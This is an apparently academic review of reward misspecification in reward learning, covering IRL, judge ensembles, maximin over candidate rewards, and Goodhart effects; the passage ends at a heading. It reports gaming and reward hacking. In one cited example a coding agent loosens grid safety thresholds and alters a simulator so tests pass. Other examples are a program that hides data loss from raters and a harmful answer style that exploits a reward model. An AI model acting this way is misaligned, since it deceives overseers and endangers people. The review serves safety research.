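Even if the designer's class of reward functions contains the true one, the feedback can eliminate it if the designer misunderstands how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which misunderstandings are harmless. In its set-up, a person with true reward $R^*$ follows some rule $g$, and the learner observes the resulting policy $g(R^*)$. The designer assumes a different rule $f$, so the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that satisfies $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Because the learner sees the whole policy, as if it had unlimited data, any error comes from assuming the wrong rule.

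| Assumed rule | Mistakes that still give the right best policies | Mistakes that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann: people choose better actions more often | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| People maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

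If the designer needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for any pattern of human error, provided that in every situation people choose the best action more often than any worse one. A bias violates this condition if it makes a worse action the most common choice in even one situation.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose a person can have something worth 10 now or something worth 20 after 50 steps. The person's considered values imply a discount rate of 0.99, which makes the later option worth 20 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 12.1 today. But the person acts impatiently, with a rate of 0.98, which makes it worth only 7.3, and so usually takes the 10. A designer who assumes 0.99, and who already knows β and the value of the first option, will infer that the later option is worth 12.0 instead of 20. Every candidate that fits the choices therefore recommends taking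 the 10, although waiting is better. More observations of the same person would only confirm the estimate of 12.0.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. At 0.5, they are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate show that however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. In 2023, they had expected a slightly wrong discount rate to lead to a slightly wrong reward.

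Potential shaping explains how this happens. Suppose the true reward includes the term $0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The term cancels at the person's rate of 0.98, so their behaviour does not reveal it. At a rate of 0.99, it leaves $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$ for every move into state $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state should cost 10 points, but the learner has no evidence of this cost. The smaller the gap between the rates, the larger $\Phi$ must be to cause the same error, but the theorem sets no limit on $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for mistakes about how actions change the world.

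Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If a person's reward function is $\epsilon R$ for a very small $\epsilon$, the Boltzmann model predicts almost random behaviour, and nearly the same behaviour for $-\epsilon R$. The two reward functions rank all policies in opposite order, yet a tiny change in behaviour can make the learner infer one instead of the other. Excluding small reward functions does not help, because adding a large shaping term makes both functions large without changing the behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. But their results concern the worst case, which here is a person whose behaviour barely reflects what they want.

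Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, for any model of a person and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's and who would be most likely to produce exactly those demonstrations, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof requires the person to differ from the model at exactly the demonstrated actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

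They then prove a more hopeful result for smoother models. If the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards with at least some minimum curvature $\kappa$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value of $\theta$, $\pi^*$ is how the person really behaves and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. A model that is twice as good therefore halves the bound on the squared error. In simulations with people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, the reward error fell as the model improved. It also fell in a lunar-landing game when Hong and colleagues moved their model step by step towards a policy that imitated ten real players. In each of these tests, the learner had only one unknown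 number to find, such as the position of the landing pad, so they could not reveal errors from a value with no term.

Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still recommend different behaviour, as $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ do when $\epsilon$ is small. They also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward and does not establish whether the curvature condition usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, and they warn that someone could rely on the bound there without knowing that it fails. The disagreement is about how large the error is likely to be. The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so more data does not shrink it.

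A designer could avoid some of Skalse and Abate's results by allowing only certain kinds of reward function but, as they point out, would then need to make sure that the true reward function is one of them. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward also does not solve the problem, because a person who always takes the best action under $R$ behaves exactly like one who always takes the worst action under $-R$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that a preference for simple explanations still leaves a learner that infers both with degenerate solutions.

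### Options that people did not have

A choice is evidence about someone's values only in relation to the alternatives they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

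Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by whether the person could have chosen the best option and by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one. They simulated people who demonstrated routes through four grids containing lava. For each class of mistake they ran 24 trials and measured regret, which is how much less reward a robot earned when it assumed the wrong options than when it knew the real ones.

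| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real options and some others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some real options missing, some others added | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real options and some others | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some real options missing, some others added | 2.059 |

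Negative regret means the mistake helped. The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did, but the largest regret in class B3 was 24.7. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava. The robot's prior gave the true reward function some probability, so realizability held, but the feedback still led the robot to the opposite conclusion.

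They also prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person chooses the same option from either set and any pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Each harmful mistake is then as likely as the reverse mistake, which helps by the same amount. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee cannot rely on this average, because the harmful mistakes still occur.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies a similar problem with a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but steers so clumsily that at least 75% of the coffee always spills. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible, and under both hypotheses assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With a reward of plus or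 minus the fraction spilled and β = 5, each demonstration that spills 75% multiplies the odds in favour of wanting to spill by 12. After ten demonstrations, the odds are about 72 billion to one. If the robot instead assumed that the person could only spill 75% or 100%, the same demonstrations would give odds of about 270,000 to one in favour of wanting the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that assumes too many options becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few learns nothing. They therefore recommend assuming too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming many options, because that makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. The advice differs because the people in class A2 could choose the best option, while the person with the coffee could not.

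A maximin designer is safer assuming that people have too few options than too many, as long as people choose the best option they have. The best of everything a person could do is also the best in any smaller set that includes it, so the true reward function always fits the choice. But the candidate set may then be so wide that the worst-case guarantee is useless. Waiting for the person to demonstrate the other options is slow. With only two options and β = 5, Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the person has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

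### Harms that raters cannot see

The ideal result for comparisons in *When Your AIs Deceive You* assumes that the person comparing sees everything that happens. Suppose instead that raters compare two programs by looking only at their output. One program lists the records it could not process. The other silently deletes them, which makes its output look cleaner. If 80% of raters prefer the cleaner output, the fitted reward difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of the program that deletes records.

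Adding a term for lost data to the reward function does not correct this. The weight of the fifth terrain stayed uncertain because the expert never faced a choice about it, but here raters have compared programs with and without data loss many times and have usually preferred the ones that lose data. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated weight on data loss settles on a positive number and the uncertainty about it disappears.

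### More comparisons of the wrong kind

In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, which gives an estimated log-odds of 0.405. Suppose A is longer and raters favour length. On quality alone, only 45% would choose A, so the true log-odds is −0.2 and the extra length adds 0.605. The designer doesn't know this and calculates the usual interval.

| Comparisons | 95% interval | Radius needed to reach −0.2, in standard errors | Confidence level with that radius |
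|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.395 to 1.206 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.005 to 0.805 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.365 to 0.445 | 30 | Within one part in 10¹⁹⁰ of 100% |

With 25 comparisons, the interval includes the true value only because it is so wide. With 44 or more comparisons at the same 60–40 split, it excludes the true value. The estimate is off by 0.605 in every row, but the standard error shrinks, so the radius needed is about $0.30\sqrt{n}$ standard errors for $n$ comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons that is 30 standard errors, which no designer who sets the radius by a confidence level would choose. The radius would have to reflect how wrong the raters might be, which can't be inferred from the number of comparisons.

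Comparing more answers may not expose the mistake, because a reward function that adds a length bonus to quality can fit all the choices.

### Common and judge-specific error

Reward models trained on these comparisons will all learn the bonus for length. Different random starting points can make the models disagree about details, but not about a pattern found throughout the data. A shared base model can also give them all the same mistake, since each reward model begins with the same representation of the text.

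Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that judges share from those that differ between them. A judge here is any model that scores answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$, judge $j$ gives the score

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer (and no longer a number of standard errors), $b_j$ is how generous the judge is on that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the answer. The errors average zero over the possible answers, because $b_j$ absorbs any constant part.

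In the simplest case, $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ belongs to judge $j$ alone. If these parts are independent and the judges are equally generous, then for $K$ judges

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and $D$ is the disagreement, the variance of the scores across judges. The shared error does not appear in the formula for disagreement.

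Suppose ten judges each have an error variance of 1. If they share nine-tenths of it, their average score has an error variance of 0.91 and their disagreement is only 0.09. If they share none of it, the average has an error variance of 0.1 and the disagreement is 0.9. The group that disagrees ten times as much therefore has about one-ninth the error variance in its average. Disagreement can also overstate error, because judges who differ in generosity disagree even when they rank all the answers the same way.

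Taking the lowest score instead of the average does not remove the shared error either. If the judges are equally generous, the lowest score is $q + b + c + \min_j u_j$, so a maximin policy can protect against the judge-specific errors $u_j$, but $c$ passes through unchanged.

### The identification limit

A designer might hope to estimate $c$ from the scores and subtract it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never determine it. Take any function $h(x,a)$ that averages zero over the possible answers to each prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is $q + h$ and every judge's error is $e_j - h$. The score that judge $j$ gives in this world is

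$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j,$$

exactly as before. The new errors still average zero, because both $e_j$ and $h$ do. Disagreement is the same, because the scores are. The function $h$ can be as large as one likes and can favour any answers, so the scores are compatible with any ranking of the answers by quality.

Suppose three judges score two equally likely answers.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Quality in world 1 | Quality in world 2 |
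|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |

In world 1, the judges make errors of at most 0.2 and rank the answers correctly. In world 2, all three overrate A by about 1 and underrate B by about 1, perhaps because A is longer. The scores fit both worlds, so a designer who has only the scores cannot tell which answer is better.

The proof covers every statistic that can be calculated from the scores, including the average, the minimum, the variance and the correlations between judges. It also covers the price-based rule of Hahami and colleagues, which uses only the distribution of the scores. Adding more judges doesn't help, because $h$ can change all their errors at once. Requiring $h$ to average zero is a minor restriction, because adding a constant to the quality of every answer to a prompt would not change which answer is best.

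The proof does not cover information from outside the scores. A designer could assume that length has no effect on quality and treat every effect of length on the scores as error, but could not confirm that assumption from the scores. Another option is an anchor, a separate measure of quality such as an exact check of the answer to a mathematics problem. If the anchor is a judge with independent errors, those errors look exactly like a mistake that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can remove this effect if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

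Such anchors are hard to find where they would be most useful. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families as possible anchors. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems, where exact answers are available anyway, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also used anchors to calculate an upper limit on how much quality a designer could lose by picking the highest-scoring answer. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

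## What a maximin policy does to a value that every candidate omits

Suppose a designer has no reliable anchors and uses a candidate set that contains a shared mistake. The simplest such mistake is to omit something people value from every candidate reward function. A maximin policy will give up all of that value whenever doing so frees something the candidates reward, even though nothing in its objective penalizes the value itself.

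### Why the value falls to its floor

The argument needs three premises:

1. Every candidate gives the omitted value no weight, so a change in that value alone changes no candidate's score.
2. The omitted value competes with things that the candidates do reward for a limited resource, such as money, time or space.
3. The system can move that resource from one use to another.

The maximin policy then leaves the omitted value at its floor, the lowest level that circumstances allow. To see why, suppose a policy leaves it any higher. The system could take a little of the resource away from the omitted value and divide it among all the things that the candidates reward. Every candidate's score would rise, and with a finite number of candidates the lowest score would rise too. So the original policy did not have the highest worst-case value. (The system has to divide the resource because a candidate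 may reward only one of those things, and its score would stay the same if the whole amount went to another.)

A maximin policy is cautious because the candidates disagree. Huang and colleagues' agent avoided the fifth terrain because some candidates gave it a very low score. Here no candidate's score drops when the omitted value falls, so the worst case over the set gives the system no reason to protect that value, however much the candidates disagree about other things.

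### Twelve hours in a care home

Suppose a scheduling system divides twelve hours of staff time in a care home. It gives $a$ hours to nursing, $b$ to cleaning and $c$ to keeping the residents company. The true score is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b + \sqrt c$, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The designer's candidates have no term for company:

$$r_w = w\sqrt a + (1-w)\sqrt b,$$

where the designer knows only that $w$ lies in some range centred on ½, such as 0.3 to 0.7.

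Staff currently spend four hours on each task. Every candidate gives this schedule $2w + 2(1-w) = 2.00$, and its true score is 6.00.

To find the maximin schedule, note that a candidate's score changes along a straight line as $w$ changes. The lowest score over the range is therefore no higher than the average of the scores at its two ends, which is the score at $w$ = ½. Because the square root curves downwards,

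$$\frac{\sqrt a + \sqrt b}{2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{a+b}{2}} \;\le\; \sqrt 6 \approx 2.45.$$

No schedule can guarantee more than $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. The schedule (6, 6, 0) achieves this because its score under every candidate is $w\sqrt6 + (1-w)\sqrt6 = \sqrt6$. It is the only schedule that does, since both inequalities become equalities only if $a = b$ and $a + b = 12$. The maximin policy therefore ends all company for the residents. This raises the worst-case value from 2.00 to 2.45 but lowers the true score from 6.00 to $2\sqrt6 \approx 4.90$.

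For this family of reward functions, the proof doesn't depend on the width of the range. A range from 0.49 to 0.51 gives the same schedule and guarantee as a range from 0 to 1, and so does the single candidate $w$ = ½. Moving the centre of the range away from ½ does change how the system divides time between nursing and cleaning. If $w$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the maximin schedule gives 8.3 hours to nursing and 3.7 to cleaning, but still none to company.

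Maximin protects the residents from the uncertainty represented in the candidate set. A designer who trusted a single candidate with $w$ = 0.9 would give nursing 11.9 hours and cleaning 0.1, which gives a true score of 3.83.

Setting the zero point at the status quo, as Taylor proposed, does not make up for the omission of company. Every candidate would score the new schedule 0.45 higher than the current one, so the change would look like a guaranteed improvement even though it is actually a loss of 1.10.

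With square roots the loss has a limit, because the true value of company cannot fall below zero. Replacing every square root with a natural logarithm removes that limit. The logarithm is also concave, so the same proof gives the same schedule, and the worst-case value rises from 1.39 to 1.79. The true score starts at 4.16 and falls without bound as $c$ approaches zero. It is −1.0 when residents get a hundredth of an hour of company and −10.2 when they get a millionth. The maximin rule still requires taking away that last hundredth of an hour, although doing so adds less than 0.001 to the worst-case value.

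### A general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result for a single reward function. In their model, the state of the world $s$ consists of $L$ attributes, all of which a human cares about. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- The robot can reach only states with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
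- Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$.
- The robot's proxy utility depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually through feasible states, and its proxy utility approaches the highest value possible.

They show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. The proof uses the exchange argument again. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher.

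Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a bad result. If an hour of care were worth the same whatever staff did with it, the true score would be $a + b + c$, and moving from (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0) would leave it at 12.

Their main theorem gives the condition for harm. Suppose that for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Then for any $u$, any such proxy and any missing attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually brings the human's utility down to $u$ or below. Conversely, if the condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to at least a certain level.

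The care home example meets the condition when the attributes are $\ln a$, $\ln b$ and $\ln c$. None of them can exceed ln 12, so nursing and cleaning together contribute at most 4.97, and a large enough fall in $\ln c$ outweighs that. The true score drops to −10 only if the floor on company is as low as about a millionth of an hour. If a law guaranteed residents one hour of company, the maximin schedule would be (5.5, 5.5, 1) and the true score would fall only from 4.16 to 3.41.

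Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Every other choice of two attributes also ends in a loss. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy's best state has a true utility of 14.1, while an equal division among all four attributes would give 20. The care home with square roots is the same model with three attributes, $\sqrt a$, $\sqrt b$ and $\sqrt c$, whose squares add up to 12.

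The theorem extends easily to a set of candidates. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be candidates that all depend on the same $J$ attributes and are continuous and strictly increasing in each, and let $m(s) = \min_i r_i(s)$. Then $m$ depends only on those $J$ attributes and is continuous. It is also strictly increasing in each, because raising one attribute raises every $r_i$ and therefore the smallest of them. So the theorem covers $m$ as a proxy utility, and a robot that maximises the worst case over the set maximises $m$. The theorem still applies if we add more candidates of this kind, although $m$ may change.

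A candidate that ignores one of the $J$ attributes, as $r_w$ ignores cleaning when $w$ = 1, is not strictly increasing in all of them. The first result still holds because the robot can still raise all $J$ attributes together. But the argument no longer applies if the set includes a candidate that rewards the missing attribute.

### When the harm is small

The harm depends on the premises, and each of them can fail.

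The omitted value may rise along with something the candidates reward. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks complements if effort on one lowers the cost of more effort on the other, and substitutes if it raises that cost. Suppose staff talk to residents while they nurse and clean, so that each hour of either also provides $k$ hours' worth of company. The true score becomes $\sqrt a + \sqrt b + \sqrt{c + k(a+b)}$.

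| Company from an hour of other work ($k$) | True score at (4, 4, 4) | True score at (6, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 4.90 |
| 0.10 | 6.19 | 5.99 |
| 0.25 | 6.45 | 6.63 |

At $k$ = 0.1, most of the loss is gone. Above about $k$ = 0.17, the maximin schedule is better than the current one, even though it still includes no time solely for company.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider this case in a similar model, where an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality and an evaluator measures only some of them. They argue that effort on the measured dimensions can also improve the unmeasured ones, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. In the care home with $k$ = 0.25, the remaining distortion is tiny,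 since the best possible schedule scores only 0.002 more than (6, 6, 0).

The same model also covers an agent whose behaviour depends partly on the true objective, perhaps because of earlier training. If the evaluation and the true objective count equally, and the evaluation gives nursing and cleaning their true weights, the schedule becomes (5.3, 5.3, 1.3) and the true score is 5.77. Company loses two-thirds of its time, but the total loss is about a fifth of what it was when behaviour did not depend on the true objective.

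A reward model omits a value if its score does not respond to that value, regardless of how many outputs the model has. Wang and Huang claim that a reward model that outputs a single score covers only one dimension of quality, however complex the model is. This does not follow, because the true objective in their analysis is also a single number, a weighted sum of every dimension, and an agent that maximised it would neglect none of them.

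In other cases the omitted value does not depend on the same resource. If volunteers provide the companionship and the system schedules only paid staff, it gains nothing by reducing the volunteers' visits or by protecting them. If two schedules have the same worst-case value but one fills the visiting room with cleaning equipment, the maximin rule ranks them equally.

A similar thing happens if the candidates stop rewarding extra time at some point. Suppose no candidate rewards more than three hours of nursing or three of cleaning. The system can then use six hours in any way without changing its worst-case value, so whether the residents get company depends on how it breaks ties. This is why the theorem requires a proxy that always increases.

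Weak optimisation also limits the harm, and can even make an incomplete set of candidates useful. Suppose the care home starts with one hour of nursing, one of cleaning and ten of company, and the system moves time from company to nursing and cleaning in equal shares.

| Nursing and cleaning, hours each | Company, hours | Worst-case value | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
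| 3 | 6 | 1.73 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.24 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 4.90 |

A system that could move only six hours would do what people want. One that could move eight would do almost as well. Moving the last two hours lowers the true reward by 0.99. If staff had initially spent less than two-thirds of an hour each on nursing and cleaning, even the final schedule would have been an improvement.

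Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the early gains are guaranteed under certain conditions. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Small enough changes that raise the proxy also raise true utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and gives them their true value at the starting state, and if the robot takes from the other attributes only what it needs. At (1, 1, 10), an extra hour of nursing or cleaning is worth about three times as much as an hour of company. At (4, 4, 4), an extra hour of each is worth the same, so the guarantee no longer holds.

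Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion by a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They describe conditions under which a very capable agent that maximises a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective carries an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be safe here because it would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

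They also prove that limited optimisation can improve on the best policy available without any information about the true reward. For any limit on how much information a proxy carries about that reward, however small, some proxy within the limit gives this improvement at some strength of optimisation. The theorem requires that some of the uninformed policies are really better than others. But it shows only that such a proxy and strength exist. A designer who does not know the true score cannot tell when to stop from the worst-case value, which rises in every row of the care-home table.

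### When a candidate tracks the value by correlation

One possible objection is that a value every candidate omits is usually still rewarded indirectly. For example, care homes with more nursing may also have more company, so a candidate that rewards nursing would also reward company, even without a term for it.

Whether this protects the residents depends on why the two go together. If staff talk while they nurse, more nursing produces more company whatever the schedule. But suppose the feedback comes from days on which the number of staff hours $T$ varied and staff always split the hours equally. The true score on such a day is $3\sqrt{T/3}$, exactly three times the score that every candidate gives, so the candidates correlate perfectly with the true score. That correlation depends on the equal split, which the system abandons when it chooses (6, 6, 0).

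*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation. The policy that exploits the proxy reward makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on human driving doesn't show that the two agree when cars stop this way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how far a correlation can be trusted. Their candidate set contains every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. Scale the proxy so that its average under the reference policy is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and let $P$ be its average under a new policy $\pi$. If the true reward is in the set, it improves by at least

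$$r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2},$$

in units of its own standard deviation under the reference policy. Here $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they behave identically, and it is never smaller than $P^2$.

Suppose $r$ = 0.6 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ has its smallest possible value, 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.6. At $\chi^2$ = 1.56 the guaranteed improvement is zero, and at 3 the formula allows a loss of 0.53. Two policies can therefore have the same proxy score but very different guarantees. The formula also requires that the new policy only take actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, so it doesn't apply to (6, 6, 0) when staff have always split their hours equally.

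This set can include reward functions that depend on values the designer never thought of, because it is not confined to a list of features. Liu, Sun and Zheng also tested a version that uses only weighted sums of known features, which is closer to the care home. In one of their tasks, a simulated pandemic, the proxy rewards few infections, mild restrictions and smooth changes of policy. The true reward adds a political term with the same weight as infections. When they evaluated the policies on features absent from training, the restricted version's worst-case performance declined, while the unrestricted version's hardly changed. According to them, the restricted version loses its advantage when its assumptions about the features are wrong.

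The correlation between a measure and the true goal can also disappear without harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as the goal plus an error, and model optimisation by keeping only the cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the correlation among the remaining cases shrinks to zero, yet the average goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, the average goal is about four-fifths of the threshold when the threshold is high.

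The outcome differs when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already shown that such errors can make further optimisation useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors accompany the smallest values of the goal, so the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. The care home resembles this case more than the normal distribution, because the highest-scoring schedules take the most time from company. A positive correlation across ordinary days does not change that trade-off, which appears once total hours are fixed.

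### Low training error with high regret

In the equal-split data, the reward function $3r_w$ has no training error for any value of $w$, but it gives (6, 6, 0) a score of 7.35 when the true score is 4.90. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises proofs, developed with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, that show how general this problem is. They call it error-regret mismatch, which occurs when a reward model is accurate on average over its training data but the policy that maximises it falls far short of the best policy.

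A reward model with low training error can still produce a bad policy, because training error is an average over the data, while the policy chooses which answers to give. Suppose a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request is worth 1 and a harmful answer is worth 0. One unusual style of harmful answer, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space, makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples. If the reward model wrongly gives that style 1.1 and is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.00011. But the policy that maximises this reward gives a harmful answer in that style to every dangerous request.

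Lukas and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below a chosen limit leads to a policy with low regret. Any distribution that gives every situation and action some probability is safe if the limit is strict enough. But the required limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest case, so it is impractical for a language model with an enormous number of possible answers. For a fixed limit, a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy relies on actions that are rare enough in the data.

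Sometimes no training distribution is safe. If there are 1,000 harmful styles with no answers in common, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, whatever data the designer collects. Being wrong about that style then adds only about 0.001 to a reward model's average error. Penalising the policy for departing from a reference policy, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, doesn't solve this in general, because the proof also covers that method if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

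These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low training error exists, but not that training would produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case.

Maximin can prevent this kind of failure if the set is wide enough. With accurate data, the true reward function has no training error, so a set of all reward functions with low training error would include it. The maximin policy would then avoid the harmful style, because the true reward function gives that style 0, while a refusal could still score well under every candidate that fits the common cases closely. The care home's set does not include the true reward function, because all its candidates depend only on nursing and cleaning. Each candidate fits the equal-split data perfectly, but each also gives (6, 6, 0) the same inflated score.

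## Evidence from groups of reward models that fail together

The candidate reward functions for the care home shared a mistake because the designer wrote all of them without a term for company. Developers of language models rarely write reward functions by hand. Some train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat the lowest score as the worst case. Experiments with such groups show which mistakes this method removes and which remain.

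### A minimum over a few trained models

A group of $K$ reward models is a candidate set with $K$ members. For each answer, the designer takes the lowest of the $K$ scores and trains the policy to raise that score. Like the lower bounds for single answers, this is slightly more pessimistic than maximin. If one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3, each model's average is 2, but the average of the lowest scores is 1.

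The radius of a confidence set follows from the number of comparisons and the chance of error the designer will tolerate, while the width of a group of reward models depends on how much its members differ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the comparisons cover all of them, training has a single best solution, and every run on the same data reaches it. The group then contains one candidate, even if there are so few comparisons that a confidence set would be very wide. Neural networks trained with different random seeds do learn different rewards, but that spread comes from the randomness of training and need not match the error from having collected these comparisons and not others.

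The number of members also roughly controls how pessimistic the minimum is, as the radius of an uncertainty set would. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below it. The method does not tie either figure to a probability that the true reward is in the set.

Maximin's guarantee for an answer fails when every reward model in the group overrates it. Suppose each of five models is equally likely to overrate or underrate an answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it one time in 32. Suppose instead that each error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, all drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero. All five models then overrate the answer only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than each of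 the five separate parts. Any of these six numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens one time in six. With a hundred models, the chance is one in 101, compared with far less than one in a trillion if the errors were independent.

Taking the minimum across reward models also requires their scores to share a zero point, which comparisons do not supply. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) set one in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. A model that would have scored a pair 12 and 10 then tends towards 1 and −1, which expresses the same preference.

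### Less over-optimisation in 2023

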